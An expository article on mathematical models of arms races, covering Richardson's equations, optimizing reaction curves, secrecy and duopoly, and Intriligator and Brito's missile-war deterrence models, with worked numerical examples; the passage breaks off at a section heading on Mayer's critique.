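# Arms Races as Deliberate Choice: Optimizing and Differential-Game Models of Arms Accumulation

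## What did Richardson's equations leave out?

In an arms race, two hostile powers compete over a long period to build up their military strength. Researchers use mathematical models to try to explain how fast the two sides arm, whether the build-up levels off, and at what height. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist and pioneer of numerical weather forecasting, developed the best-known early model. He began writing equations about war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, and he described two states that react to each other's weapons at fixed rates. From the 1960s, economists and control theorists (who study how to steer a system over time) replaced the fixed reaction with a decision in which a state weighs the security that weapons bring against the consumption it gives up to pay for them.

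If arming is a choice rather than a reflex, people who want to slow a race can do more than try to weaken the reflex. A change in costs, in what each side can observe or in what it expects of the other may change the outcome. A build-up can also be called a mistake, and Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether arming was a state's best way to be secure. The same issue now arises for AI companies, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that choose between racing and pacing themselves.

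### The equations

Let x and y be the weapon stocks of two states. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each stock changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, k is the *defence coefficient*: every unit of weapons the rival holds adds k units a year to the first state's arming. The *fatigue coefficient* a slows that arming, because a state with a large arsenal finds it harder to bear more. The *grievance term* g is the part of arming that does not depend on either state's stock. The corresponding terms for the second state are l, b and h. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938), the equations represent the interaction of fear with cost and grievances. The four coefficients are positive, but g and h may have either sign, and a negative value means that the state is content with the status quo.

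If both states scrap all their arms but still hold grievances, x and y are zero while dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h are positive, so rearmament begins immediately. Richardson concluded that disarmament lasts only if the grievances are satisfied too.

To find where the race could come to rest, set both rates of change to zero. That gives two straight lines, ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The first shows the stock at which the first state would stop arming for any given stock of its rival, and the second does the same for the other side. Solving the pair gives the equilibrium:

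x* = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y* = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The lines cross exactly once unless ab = kl, when they are parallel.

An equilibrium is only interesting if the two states would move towards it. Write X and Y for the distances of the two stocks from x* and y*. The grievance terms drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Solutions of this pair grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ solves

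λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

and so

λ = ½ [ −(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl) ].

The number under the square root is positive, so both values of λ are real and the stocks do not cycle endlessly. One value is always negative, and the other is negative exactly when **ab > kl**, which is Richardson's stability condition. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

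One extra weapon on the first side raises the second side's resting stock by l/b, which in turn raises the first side's by k/a times that amount. Each full round of reaction is therefore kl/ab times the size of the last, so the rounds shrink and their sum is finite if kl/ab is below one, and they grow if it is above one.

### Settling down or running away

The following numbers are illustrative. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, suggest that the restraint from a state's own arms works on the timescale of a parliament's life. Taking that as five years gives a = b = 0.2 a year. In both cases, g = h = 5 units a year and both sides start with no weapons. The two cases differ only in how strongly each side reacts to the other.

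| Year | Each side's stock, k = l = 0.1 | Each side's stock, k = l = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 86 |
| 20 | 43 | 319 |
| 30 | 48 | 954 |

In the weaker-reaction case, ab is 0.04 and kl is 0.01, and the race levels off at 50 units each. If neither side reacted to the other, each would stop at 25. Mutual fear doubles the arsenals, but the race is still stable. With the stronger reaction, kl is 0.09. The formulas now give an equilibrium of minus 50 units, which is impossible for a stock of weapons, and both stocks grow without limit at a rate that approaches 10 per cent a year. This unlimited growth is called *runaway*, a term that does not apply to a race that settles at a finite level, however high.

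An arms race can run away even when neither state has a grievance. If both states still react strongly but are content, with g = h = −5, the equilibrium moves to plus 50 and is a tipping point. Two states that start at 40 units each disarm, while two that start at 60 each keep arming forever. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connect this case to Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame as aggressive intent is really defensiveness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a similar dividing line between containment and runaway in a contest between AI attack and defence.

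Richardson thought he had seen a runaway arms race in the years before 1914. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and plotted each year's increase against the total. The points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, which equals k − a under his simplifying assumption of two identical alliances. The line met the axis at about £195 million, which he took to be the spending offset by goodwill between the alliances. Spending above that level more than doubled every year, from roughly £4 million to 10, 20, 44 and then 94 million. However, the fit rests on only four points, and a purely domestic arms boom could produce the same curve. The meaning of the variables also changed. Here x and y were budgets, but by 1938 Richardson had redefined x as threats minus co-operation,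 with trade counting as co-operation. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, regards this looseness as both a strength and a weakness, because it lets the equations fit many settings but makes it hard to say what would refute them.

Delay alone can destabilize a race that meets the condition ab > kl. Faria and Martynyuk let each side respond to past levels of both stocks, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. They derive the longest delay at which the equilibrium remains stable, and find that Hill's 1978 calculation had set it three times too high. For the stable case in the table, their formula gives 5.2 years. With a longer delay, any small lead alternates between the two sides in growing swings, unlike in a runaway race.

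### A stable race and a stable peace

So far, "stability" has meant only that the stocks settle down, but strategists usually mean something else. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability between nuclear powers as a situation in which neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) points out that the term's defenders have never agreed on one definition. Its narrowest sense, however, contains the same two conditions, called crisis stability and arms race stability.

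Both conditions concern incentives, which Richardson's equations leave out. States in the equations do not weigh reasons for and against arming, and they have no option to attack. Richardson connected the equations to war by suggesting that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, although, as Smith remarks, it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) argued for a new kind of model on the grounds that the simple models in Richardson's tradition could not deal with crisis stability.

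*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) shows that once attack is an option, either kind of stability can exist without the other. In its model, two equal states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of weapons and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient enough, both build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage, the states stop at one unit each. If they need only 1.5 to one, the states go on to three units each. A treaty that froze them at two would be dangerous, because if one side built another unit and the other did not, it would have three against two, which is just enough to win. When m falls to one, the states build in every period for ever, but neither attacks.

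Intriligator and Brito (1984) reached a similar conclusion in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, using a model of missile war. Depending on where the two arsenals start and finish, an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race can lead to war. A runaway arms race is still ruinously expensive, whatever its effect on the risk of war. But the condition ab > kl concerns the size of arsenals and does not predict peace.

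### What people would do if they stopped to think

Richardson wrote that his equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He thought the process they describe would happen if instinct and tradition went uncontrolled, but he did not regard it as inevitable. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951), he defended treating large groups as deterministic because they behave more regularly than individuals, but warned that this treatment is a caricature. He also invented a critic who complained that the theory left out aggression planned by a leader like moves in chess, and he conceded the point.

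The most basic omission is an objective. The equations give the speed of arming without giving its purpose, and this leaves the coefficients open to several readings. Smith lists three for the fatigue coefficient: exhaustion from heavy spending, as Richardson had it; the speed at which a state closes the gap between the arsenal it has and the one it wants; or bureaucratic inertia. The choice of reading is not a quibble. Rewrite the first equation as

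dx/dt = a(x̂ − x), where x̂ = (k/a)y + g/a.

Now x̂ is a desired stock, and a is only the speed at which the state approaches it. On Richardson's reading, a wearier public raises a but not k, which makes the race more stable. On the second reading, k/a is the part that reflects what the state wants, so a higher a raises k in proportion. The ratio kl/ab doesn't change, and the public's weariness has no effect on whether the race grows without limit. The same equation supports opposite advice, and we can tell which is right only by explaining where the desired stock comes from.

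The equations also leave out a budget. In the runaway case above, arming eventually grows by 10 per cent a year. An economy growing at 3 per cent cannot sustain that indefinitely, however rich it is at the start, yet the fatigue term never becomes strong enough to halt the growth. The two states also form no expectations. Even after watching each other arm for 20 years, they respond only to current stocks. A government that foresaw its rival's reply might hold back, or it might build early to get ahead, but the equations allow neither. Because the coefficients are constant, neither state can consider where the race is heading and decide to stop.

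Economists and game theorists fill these gaps with a few standard ideas. *Utility* is a number that ranks outcomes from a state's own point of view, and it rises with both security and consumption. A *budget constraint* means that consumption and military spending together cannot exceed the national product. A state's *best response* to a rival's choice is the choice that gives it the highest utility within its budget. Plotting a state's best arms stock against every possible stock of its rival gives a *reaction curve*, which corresponds to Richardson's straight lines but is derived from deliberate choice.

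A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other classic model of an arms race, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so in equilibrium both arm and end up worse off than if neither had. The game includes the choice that Richardson's model lacks, but it leaves out the accumulation of weapons from one year to the next, which is one of Fearon's criticisms of it. A model that combines choice and accumulation must also specify whether a state commits to a whole schedule of arming at the start or responds to what it sees along the way, a distinction that is important in the later models.

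Two more ideas bring in time. *Discounting* gives less weight to later benefits and costs: at a discount rate r, something t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its present value, so at 5 per cent a year a benefit 20 years off counts for a little over a third. *Depreciation*, written δ, is the share of a stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If u is the rate at which the first state builds weapons, its stock changes according to dx/dt = u − δx. Setting this equal to Richardson's first equation turns his reflex into a building rule:

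u = ky − (a − δ)x + g

A state that did stop to think would follow this rule only if it served the state's objective within its budget.

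## How do a utility function and a budget produce a reaction rule?

A state chooses its weapons stock x once, knowing its rival's stock y and its own yearly income N. Each unit of weapons costs q a year to keep, so the state has C = N − qx left for consumption. Its utility is U(C, D), where D is its level of security, given by an *index of defence* D(x, y) that depends on both stocks. Brito and Intriligator use a utility function of this kind and assume that security rises with a state's own weapons, each adding less than the one before, and falls with the rival's. They take the index from a model of missile war, but deriving a reaction rule requires only its general shape.

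The state does best to add weapons until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

(∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂x) = q(∂U/∂C)

The left side is the utility of the security that one more unit of arms brings. The right side is the utility of the consumption that the state gives up to keep that unit. Solving this *first-order condition* for x at every possible y gives the state's reaction curve. For a state that plans over many years, Brito and Intriligator find that the same condition holds wherever the stocks stop changing, with q equal to r + δ, the discount rate plus depreciation.

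Richardson assumed that a state arms more when its rival does. In the optimizing model, whether it does so depends on its preferences. When the rival adds weapons, the state becomes less secure and values additional security more highly, which is a reason to arm. But the rival's weapons may also change how much security one more weapon adds. For a small state facing an overwhelming arsenal, another tank may make no difference, and the best reply is then to spend the money on something else. One version of Richardson's equations includes a submissiveness term that lets a much weaker side cut back. The optimizing model produces the same behaviour without an extra term when it uses an index of defence in which the rival's weapons cancel the value of the state's own.

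The smoothness of the reaction curve is also an assumption. Brubaker's *Economic Models of Arms Races* (1973) models the division of national wealth into civilian and military parts and examines a discontinuity in the military wealth that survives an attack. Where security jumps in this way, a state's chosen arms stock may also jump from one level to another, and a first-order condition cannot describe that change.

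### What each coefficient stands for

A simple illustration gives straight lines like Richardson's. Suppose a state would like to hold p units for each unit its rival holds, plus a fixed margin of m. It chooses x to make the following loss as small as possible:

(c/2)x² + (w/2)(x − py − m)²

The first term is the burden of arms, with c as its weight. The burden grows with the square of x because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The second term is the penalty for missing the security target, with weight w. Setting the derivative to zero gives cx = w(py + m − x), and so

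x = w(py + m)/(c + w).

When c = w, the state buys half the weapons it wants. It stays below that target as long as arms cost anything, so the formula's penalty for overshooting never applies.

This is still only a curve of desired stocks. To obtain an equation of Richardson's form, we need a rule for how the state moves towards the curve, and maximization does not supply one. A state that could change its stock freely would jump to the best point at once. Two rules are plausible. Under *partial adjustment*, the state closes a fixed share s of the gap between actual and desired stock each year. Under *marginal adjustment*, it arms at a speed proportional to the net benefit of one more unit, with e as the factor of proportion. Both produce dx/dt = ky − ax + g, but the coefficients have different contents:

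| Coefficient | Partial adjustment | Marginal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, k | swp/(c + w) | ewp |
| Fatigue, a | s | e(c + w) |
| Grievance, g | swm/(c + w) | ewm |

The defence coefficient rises with p, the number of weapons a state wants for each one its rival holds. The grievance term reflects the margin m. Under partial adjustment, the fatigue coefficient measures only how fast a state adjusts its arms, but under marginal adjustment it also includes the burden of arms, which is close to what Richardson meant by fatigue.

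These formulas show that a weary public makes a race more stable. Greater weariness means a higher c, which lowers only k under partial adjustment and raises only a under marginal adjustment. In both cases, the slope of the reaction curve, k/a = wp/(c + w), falls. A faster procurement system raises s or e, which does not affect the slope.

Both rules also make the state myopic, in that it acts, like Richardson's states, as if its rival's stock will not change. The static derivation gives the level of arms the state moves toward, but how fast it gets there has to be assumed.

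### Ratio goals and difference goals

The economist Michael Intriligator (1964) drew reaction curves of this kind in *Some simple models of arms races*, a short memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the military. He reduced a race to two contenders, each choosing only the size of its weapons stock, and the curves show each contender's best stock for each stock of the opponent. The memorandum puts both Richardson's model and a "ratio goal" model into this form, then allows for the strategy and constraints that both neglect. Intriligator offered the analysis as a suggestion, since real policy has many dimensions.

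Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, lists other studies, from 1951 onwards, that replaced Richardson's black box with deliberate strategies derived from goals. He traces most of them to operations research, game theory and cost-utility analysis. Reaction curves provide a common format for comparing goals that sound alike.

A state with a *ratio goal* wants a multiple of its rival's arsenal, so x = py. Smith's example is Britain, which before the First World War aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. A state with a *difference goal* wants a fixed lead, so x = y + m. If arms cost nothing, two states that each want a lead of ten will keep raising their arsenals by ten units a round forever. Their reaction curves are parallel, which is Richardson's case of ab = kl.

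Cost changes the two kinds of race in different ways. With a difference goal p is one, so the slope of the reaction curve is w/(c + w), and this is below one however small c is. Two identical states therefore always stop, at wm/c units each. If arms are cheap relative to security they stop very high (at 100 units when m = 10 and c is a tenth of w), but they stop. With a ratio goal there is no such guarantee. Two identical states settle only if wp/(c + w) is below one, or

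**p < 1 + c/w.**

The ratio each side wants has to stay below a limit that depends on how much the burden of arms weighs against security.

Let c = w = 1 and m = 10, so that the limit on p is 2. Both states start with no arms, and in each round each chooses the best stock given what the other held in the previous round.

| Round | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
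| 4 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 40.6 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 16.4 | 103.9 |
| Resting point | 10 | 20 | none |

In the middle column, each state wants one and a half times as many weapons as the other, which they cannot both have. These incompatible aims are not enough to produce a runaway race. The race settles at 20 units each because the burden of arms makes both states give up part of what they want.

With p = 3 the slope is 1.5, so each state answers an increase with one 1.5 times as large. The states in this column still weigh costs against benefits at every step and choose the best stock available, but the race has no resting point. Maximization alone therefore does not rule out a runaway race. Whether a race settles depends on what the states are trying to achieve and, if the goal is too ambitious, on what they can afford.

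### The budget ceiling

The loss function in the illustration includes a burden but no income, so nothing in it prevents a state from buying more weapons than its economy can produce. A budget limits the stock to N/q, the amount that would use up the whole income. Suppose this limit is 100 units for each side. The race with p = 3 then stops in the sixth round, with both sides at the limit. Each would prefer 155 units if it could pay for them, so neither has a reason to cut back.

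If the ceilings differ, the poorer state's limit can decide where both stop. If the second state can afford only 60 units while the first can still afford 100, the second stops at 60 and the first is satisfied with 95. If an ally then pays for two more units for the poorer state, the richer one adds three. The ceilings also change with income. If both incomes grow by 3 per cent a year and q stays the same, both ceilings and both arsenals grow by 3 per cent a year.

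No government could spend its entire budget on weapons, so Brito and Intriligator assume that the value of an additional unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. The reaction curve then has to level off before weapons take up the whole budget, although the two countries' curves may still cross at a ruinously high level of arms.

Income can also enter the reaction rule long before it becomes a hard limit. According to Smith, economists have tended to allow for the budget by adding income to Richardson's equations as an extra variable, and a second illustration shows why. Suppose that a state needs py weapons merely to avoid defeat, with p below one, and that only weapons beyond that number make it feel secure. Let its utility be

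α ln(N − qx) + (1 − α) ln(x − py),

where α is the weight on consumption. The best stock is

x = αpy + (1 − α)N/q.

This is again a straight line, but the constant is now a share of income. If two identical states could each buy 100 units of arms with their whole income, and α is 0.9 and p is 0.5, each settles at about 18 units. If both incomes double, each settles at about 36, though neither has become more hostile or afraid. In Richardson's equations, the rise in income would appear as a larger grievance term.

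Rattinger describes a 1967 model by the political scientist William Caspary as the most elaborate treatment of how economic burdens restrain an arms race. The model is nonlinear and therefore hard to estimate, and later statistical studies used cruder constraints.

Another difficulty is that a budget limits spending in a single year, whereas x is a stock built up over many years. Green, in *Economics of the Arms Race*, compares military spending to water running into a washtub and the arms race to changes in the water's level and temperature, with temperature standing for the quality of weapons. US military spending fell from about 8 to 5.2 per cent of national product during the 1970s, but the nuclear race continued. The static model avoids this problem by treating weapons as if a state rented them each year at the price q, although a state that owns its weapons has to plan beyond a single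 year.

### Duopoly and the price of secrecy

Economists already had a theory of *duopoly*, in which two firms share a market and each firm's best output depends on what it expects the other to produce. Martin McGuire's *Secrecy and the Arms Race* (1965) applied this theory to two world powers that each regard the other as the main threat. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm in the textbook case produces less when its rival produces more, while a state usually arms more when its rival does. But in both cases the two sides could do better by cooperating.

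In the numerical example above, with p = 1, both states stop at 10 units and each suffers a loss of 100, half from the burden of arms and half from falling short of the target. If neither had any weapons, each would lose only 50. But a state that secretly built 5 units while the other stayed disarmed would cut its own loss to 25 and raise the other's to 112.5. Green compares this to cartels, whose members gain by restraint and gain even more by cheating, and concludes that a disarmament agreement based on trust would collapse without legal enforcement.

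Cheating matters only if it can stay hidden for a while, and McGuire's book is about secrecy. McGuire asks what a state loses by being only 50 per cent confident, rather than certain, that its adversary has no more than a given number of missiles, whether it should insist on 95 per cent confidence when it bargains over arms control, and how it can compensate most efficiently for its uncertainty.

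The quadratic example shows why the level of confidence matters. Suppose that each side's estimate of the other's stock is right on average but has a standard error of 4 units. A state that simply minimizes its expected loss chooses the same stock as before, although secrecy raises that loss by 8. Now suppose that each state wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is planning for at least as many weapons as the other side has. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it must plan for 6.6 units more than its best estimate. With p = 1, this margin acts like an additional grievance, and the race settles at 16.6 units each instead of 10.

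Larger arsenals may also be harder to count. If the standard error is a quarter of the rival's stock, insisting on 95 per cent confidence multiplies p by 1.41. For two states with p = 1.5, this raises the slope of the reaction curve from 0.75 to 1.06, and a race that would have settled at 20 units under full information continues until the budgets run out. Neither state has changed its goal. Each is only allowing for error in its count, so exchanging accurate figures would be enough to make the race settle again.

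McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, applied the duopoly approach to dividing a fixed nuclear budget between forces that inflict damage and forces that limit it. Secrecy benefits the side that keeps it, because a defender cannot match an attacker's mix of bombers and missiles without knowing what it is. But secrecy also harms both sides. McGuire argues that military planners traditionally assume the worst, so they underestimate the damage they could do and overestimate the damage they could suffer. If both sides reason this way, both will spend more on offence than they would with good information. Sharing information would make each side feel safer with its existing forces and lead both to shift their spending in ways that benefit them both.

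McGuire thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were far from any outcome that exhausted such gains. Each could destroy half to three-quarters of the other or more, and both might benefit from cutting potential deaths one for one, from about 150 million to between 10 and 50 million. He offered two explanations for this. Each side's preferences might have made offence its best choice whatever the other did, or the people in charge might have treated the trade-off between their own and the enemy's damage as too speculative to consider. McGuire thought it probably didn't matter much which was correct, but it matters a great deal for a theory of deliberate choice, because under the second explanation nobody made the choice that the reaction curves describe.

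The economists Harold Demsetz and Robert Eisner published comments with McGuire's chapter. Demsetz complained that the chapter's case for spending more on defence rested on a belief that technology was moving in the defender's favour. Another paper at the same conference assumed that offence had a great advantage, and neither paper gave supporting evidence. Demsetz wanted the analysis to focus on the relative cost of attack and defence instead of assuming it. This is a fair criticism of static models generally, since p in the illustration is also a judgement about military technology and most of the results depend on it.

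McGuire had suggested that better defences could substitute for limits on offensive weapons, provided that both sides kept to an overall limit on strategic spending. Demsetz's other objection was that a spending limit is hard to check. A court can look up market prices to tell whether a consumer has overspent, but major weapons have no market prices. Limits on missiles are easier to check because inspectors can count the missiles as they destroy them. A budget ceiling that the two sides have agreed on therefore works only if each can see what the other is spending, unlike one that stops a race because the money has run out.

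Eisner asked whose preferences these were, and how the decision-makers are related to the people they decide for. The answer affects whether a race settles. Suppose two states have p = 1.5 and their citizens give equal weight to the burden of arms and the shortfall in security. If their governments use the same weights, the race stops at 20 units each. If the officials who choose the arsenals feel only 40 per cent of the burden, its weight, c, falls to 0.4, the slope of the reaction curve rises to 1.07, and both states arm up to their budget ceilings.

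## How did Intriligator derive arms requirements from a model of nuclear war?

The earlier examples assumed how many weapons a state wants for each one its rival holds, and how large a margin it wants on top. Similarly, a utility function with an index of defence ranks levels of security but does not show why 500 missiles should make a country safer than 400. That depends on what the missiles could do in a war, and planners' views on this may depend in turn on the weapons they already have. Brito and Intriligator give the example of the US Air Force, which favoured attacks on enemy military installations, perhaps because its bombers and land-based missiles were suited to such attacks, while the Navy, with its submarine missiles, favoured attacks on cities.

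Intriligator modeled the war first and then worked backwards. In a 1967 study, he asked how two countries would best fight a missile war. Once we know how such a war would go, we can calculate how many missiles a country needs beforehand to deter an attack.

### The missile war

Two countries enter the war with x and y missiles and no casualties. Time now runs in minutes instead of years. Each minute, the first country launches a share φ₁ of the missiles it has left, up to some maximum, and the second launches a share φ₂. Each country also divides its fire between two kinds of target. A share θ goes to the enemy's missiles, which strategists call *counterforce* targeting, and the rest goes to cities, which they call *countervalue* targeting. Suppose that a missile aimed at other missiles destroys f of them on average, and that a missile aimed at a city causes z casualties. The first country's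 missiles x and casualties K₁ then change as follows:

dx/dt = −φ₁x − fθ₂φ₂y

dK₁/dt = z(1 − θ₂)φ₂y

The country loses missiles by launching them and through enemy hits, and its casualties come from enemy fire on cities. Swapping the two countries gives another pair of equations for the second one. In the full model, f and z can differ between the two sides. Each country chooses its targets and rate of fire to get the best result at the end of the war, judged by the remaining missiles and the casualties.

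Intriligator found that a country's best plan is to fire at the maximum rate and later stop altogether, and to aim only at enemy missiles before aiming only at cities. The benefit of each shot does not depend on how the country divides the rest of its fire, so every shot goes to whichever target is worth more at that moment. Enemy missiles are worth most at the start, when destroying one prevents all the damage it could still do. Later there is less damage left to prevent, while a hit on a city counts the same at any time.

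### Flight times and empty silos

In 1974, Brito and Intriligator added two complications. Missiles take time to arrive, so a country that detects an attack can launch its own missiles before the attack lands. The attacker can also see how fast its enemy is firing but not which silos the missiles come from, so some of its shots hit empty silos.

An illustration shows how much this matters. A defender has 1,000 missiles in separate silos and launches 20 a minute. Before any attack lands, 2 per cent more of its silos are empty with each minute of firing. A shot that destroys 0.8 missiles on average when every silo is full destroys only 0.64 after ten minutes. If the attacker values a hit on a city half as much as a destroyed missile, it should switch to cities once the chance of finding an empty silo passes 37.5 per cent, or after about 19 minutes of the defender's fire. Now suppose that missiles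 take 30 minutes to arrive and the defender needs 15 minutes to respond. Only the missiles that the attacker launches in roughly the first four minutes should go to silos. (This leaves out a term in the authors' condition for how each attack changes the odds at the remaining silos.)

Emptied silos are not reloaded, so the case for aiming at silos can only weaken as the war goes on. Brito and Intriligator use this to prove that a country that attacks both missiles and cities starts with missiles and switches to cities exactly once. They also prove an exception to the early switch: if the enemy stops firing before the attacker has switched, no more silos are emptied, so the attacker keeps aiming at missiles until it has targeted every site. Both proofs concern a country that strikes first and assumes its enemy will respond in the most damaging way. Brito and Intriligator defend this assumption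 as a worst-case analysis for contingency plans.

In each country, the military authorities work out the best plan for any pair of starting arsenals and report its value to the political authorities, who use it to decide how much to spend on weapons in peacetime. This value, as a function of the two arsenals, serves as the index of defence.

### From deterrence to a straight line

Smith credits a 1975 article by Intriligator with deriving Richardson-type equations from optimizing strategies in a nuclear war. The missile-war equations lead to an equation of this type in a few steps.

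Suppose that the second country strikes first. It fires at the first country's missiles at its maximum rate φ for τ minutes, before the first country replies. In that time it launches a share S = 1 − e^(−φτ) of its arsenal and destroys fSy missiles, so the first country has x − fSy left. The first country then fires at cities, because many of the attacker's silos are now empty. If it can launch a share S′ of its surviving missiles, the casualties it inflicts are zS′(x − fSy). Let K̄ be the number of casualties that the attacker would find unacceptable. To deter the attack, the first country needs

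x ≥ fSy + K̄/(zS′).

The last term is the number of missiles that must survive, which we can call R. If the threshold is 30 million casualties, each missile would cause 200,000, and three-quarters of the survivors can be launched, R is 200. In the worst case, the attacker launches its whole arsenal before any reply, so S = 1, and the smallest stock that deters is

**x = fy + R.**

This is a straight reaction curve. Under partial adjustment at speed s, Richardson's coefficients become k = sf, a = s and g = sR. The defence coefficient now depends on how vulnerable the country's missiles are. The "grievance" term comes from the need to retaliate, and it is positive even if the country has no grievance against its rival. Richardson's stability condition, ab > kl, also acquires a military meaning. Write f₁ for the number of the first country's missiles that one attacking missile destroys, and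 f₂ for the same number on the other side. The race settles if

f₁f₂ < 1.

The formula predates Intriligator's article. In 1961, Waddell's *A Strategic Force Deterrence Model* defined the force needed for deterrence as enough weapons to absorb an attack plus enough to retaliate. Waddell credited the original model to Dalimil Kybal of Lockheed, the aircraft company. The model assumed that damage was proportional to the size of the attack, whereas Intriligator started from how each side would choose to fight. Waddell also concluded that an arms race between two well-protected forces is futile. If each attacking missile destroys half a missile, a country that wants to be able to disarm its rival must build two missiles for every one the rival adds.

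A deterrence requirement differs from the security targets in the static model because falling a little short can defeat the purpose. Suppose f = 0.5 and R = 200 on both sides, and both governments give the burden of arms the same weight as the shortfall. Each then buys half of what it needs, and they settle at 133 missiles each. After a first strike, the victim would have only 67 left, a third of what deterrence requires. A compromise that seems sensible when security rises smoothly with arms can therefore leave both countries with costly arsenals that are too small to deter an attack.

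### When no arsenal is large enough

With f = 0.5 and R = 200, two countries that both meet the full requirement for deterrence deter each other at 400 missiles each. If both start with none and repeatedly build up to the number required by the other's last total, they reach 200, 300, 350 and then 375 missiles, with each increase half the previous one.

If f rises to 1.2, no finite pair of arsenals is enough. The same process gives 200, 440, 728 and 1,074, with each increase larger than the last. Adding the two requirements shows that the countries' combined arsenal would have to be at least 1.2 times itself plus 400, which is impossible at any size.

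One shot can destroy several warheads if they share a silo. Brito and Intriligator therefore count warheads, and define f as the chance of destroying a silo multiplied by the number of warheads in it. A weapon with a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo has f = 0.5 against single-warhead missiles, while a less accurate weapon with a 40 per cent chance has f = 1.2 if each silo holds three warheads. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, note that most deterrence theorists resisted missiles with multiple warheads and that in the early 1980s many favoured a return to single-warhead missiles.

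The stability condition depends on both countries' vulnerability, so a country can benefit when its rival's weapons become safer. Suppose f is 1.2 for the first country's weapons and 0.5 for the second's, with R still 200. Mutual deterrence then requires 1,100 weapons on the first side and 750 on the second. If the first country protects its weapons enough to lower its f to 0.5, each country needs only 400. Zagare and Kilgour recall that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1959 that the United States should help the Soviet Union acquire an invulnerable retaliatory force. He worried that a weaker, vulnerable state might strike first out of fear, but in this example the stronger state would also save money.

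The straight line is less reliable for large attacks. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers an attacker whose missiles each have a 50-50 chance of destroying one of the victim's, and who wants to leave the victim with about 100.

| Victim's missiles | Attackers needed if f stays at 0.5 | Attackers needed in Schelling's example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
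| 400 | 600 | 800 |
| 800 | 1,400 | 2,400 |

The linear formula understates the number of missiles an attacker needs, because the attacker has to aim several at each target and many of the later shots hit silos that are already destroyed. This also weakens the conclusion that no arsenal is large enough when f = 1.2. Suppose two countries have equal forces, with three warheads in each silo and a 40 per cent chance of destroying a silo with each shot. An attacker that fires everything can aim three warheads at each silo. If the shots are independent, about 22 per cent of the silos survive, so both countries can keep 200 warheads after an attack if they start with about 930 each. Deterrence requires more weapons when they are more vulnerable, but in this case it is still possible.

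### Arming towards peace

In 1984, Intriligator and Brito concluded that arming can lead to peace and disarming to war. They reached this result by adding a condition for attack to the condition for deterrence, both of which Zagare and Kilgour describe. A country deters its rival if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable casualties. It attacks if its own first strike would leave the rival unable to inflict such casualties in return.

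The two thresholds can differ. Suppose 200 surviving missiles are certain to deter, while 100 or fewer would do damage the attacker could accept. With f = 0.5 and equal arsenals, the outcomes are as follows.

| Missiles on each side | Victim's missiles after a first strike | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | Either country could attack |
| 300 | 150 | Neither has enough to deter, but neither could attack safely |
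| 500 | 250 | Each deters the other |

An arms race that takes both countries from 150 to 500 missiles removes the incentive to strike first, while disarmament from 500 to 150 restores it and also gives each country reason to fear that the other will strike first. Intriligator and Brito call the dangerous area the *region of initiation* and the safe one the *cone of mutual deterrence*. Moving between them can also be dangerous, because a country that reaches 500 missiles while the other still has 150 could destroy the smaller force completely and have missiles left over. The argument does not apply to complete and lasting disarmament, because neither country would have missiles to fire.

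Better weapons can undo deterrence without any change in numbers. If both countries have 500 missiles and f rises from 0.5 to 0.85, a first strike leaves the victim with 75. Both countries are then back in the region of initiation. Intriligator and Brito therefore concluded that a qualitative arms race can make a crisis more dangerous.

Intriligator and Brito also applied the model to the Cold War, suggesting that the United States and the Soviet Union reached the cone around 1974, according to Kugler and Zagare's *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (1990). Before that, the two powers had passed through one period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger could, but no nuclear war broke out in either. Intriligator and Brito could answer that the United States did not want to attack because it was satisfied with the status quo. Kugler and Zagare doubt that this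 also explains why the Soviet Union did not attack China's small nuclear force during the Sino-Soviet split. They think luck is the best remaining explanation within this kind of theory.

The attack condition seems to describe only the opportunity to attack, with the motive assumed. A government that could disarm its rival might still see nothing to gain by it, so the model is better at showing where an attack would be feasible than at predicting one. In later models, a government decides whether to attack by weighing what it would gain and lose.

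### Mayer's critique and the reply

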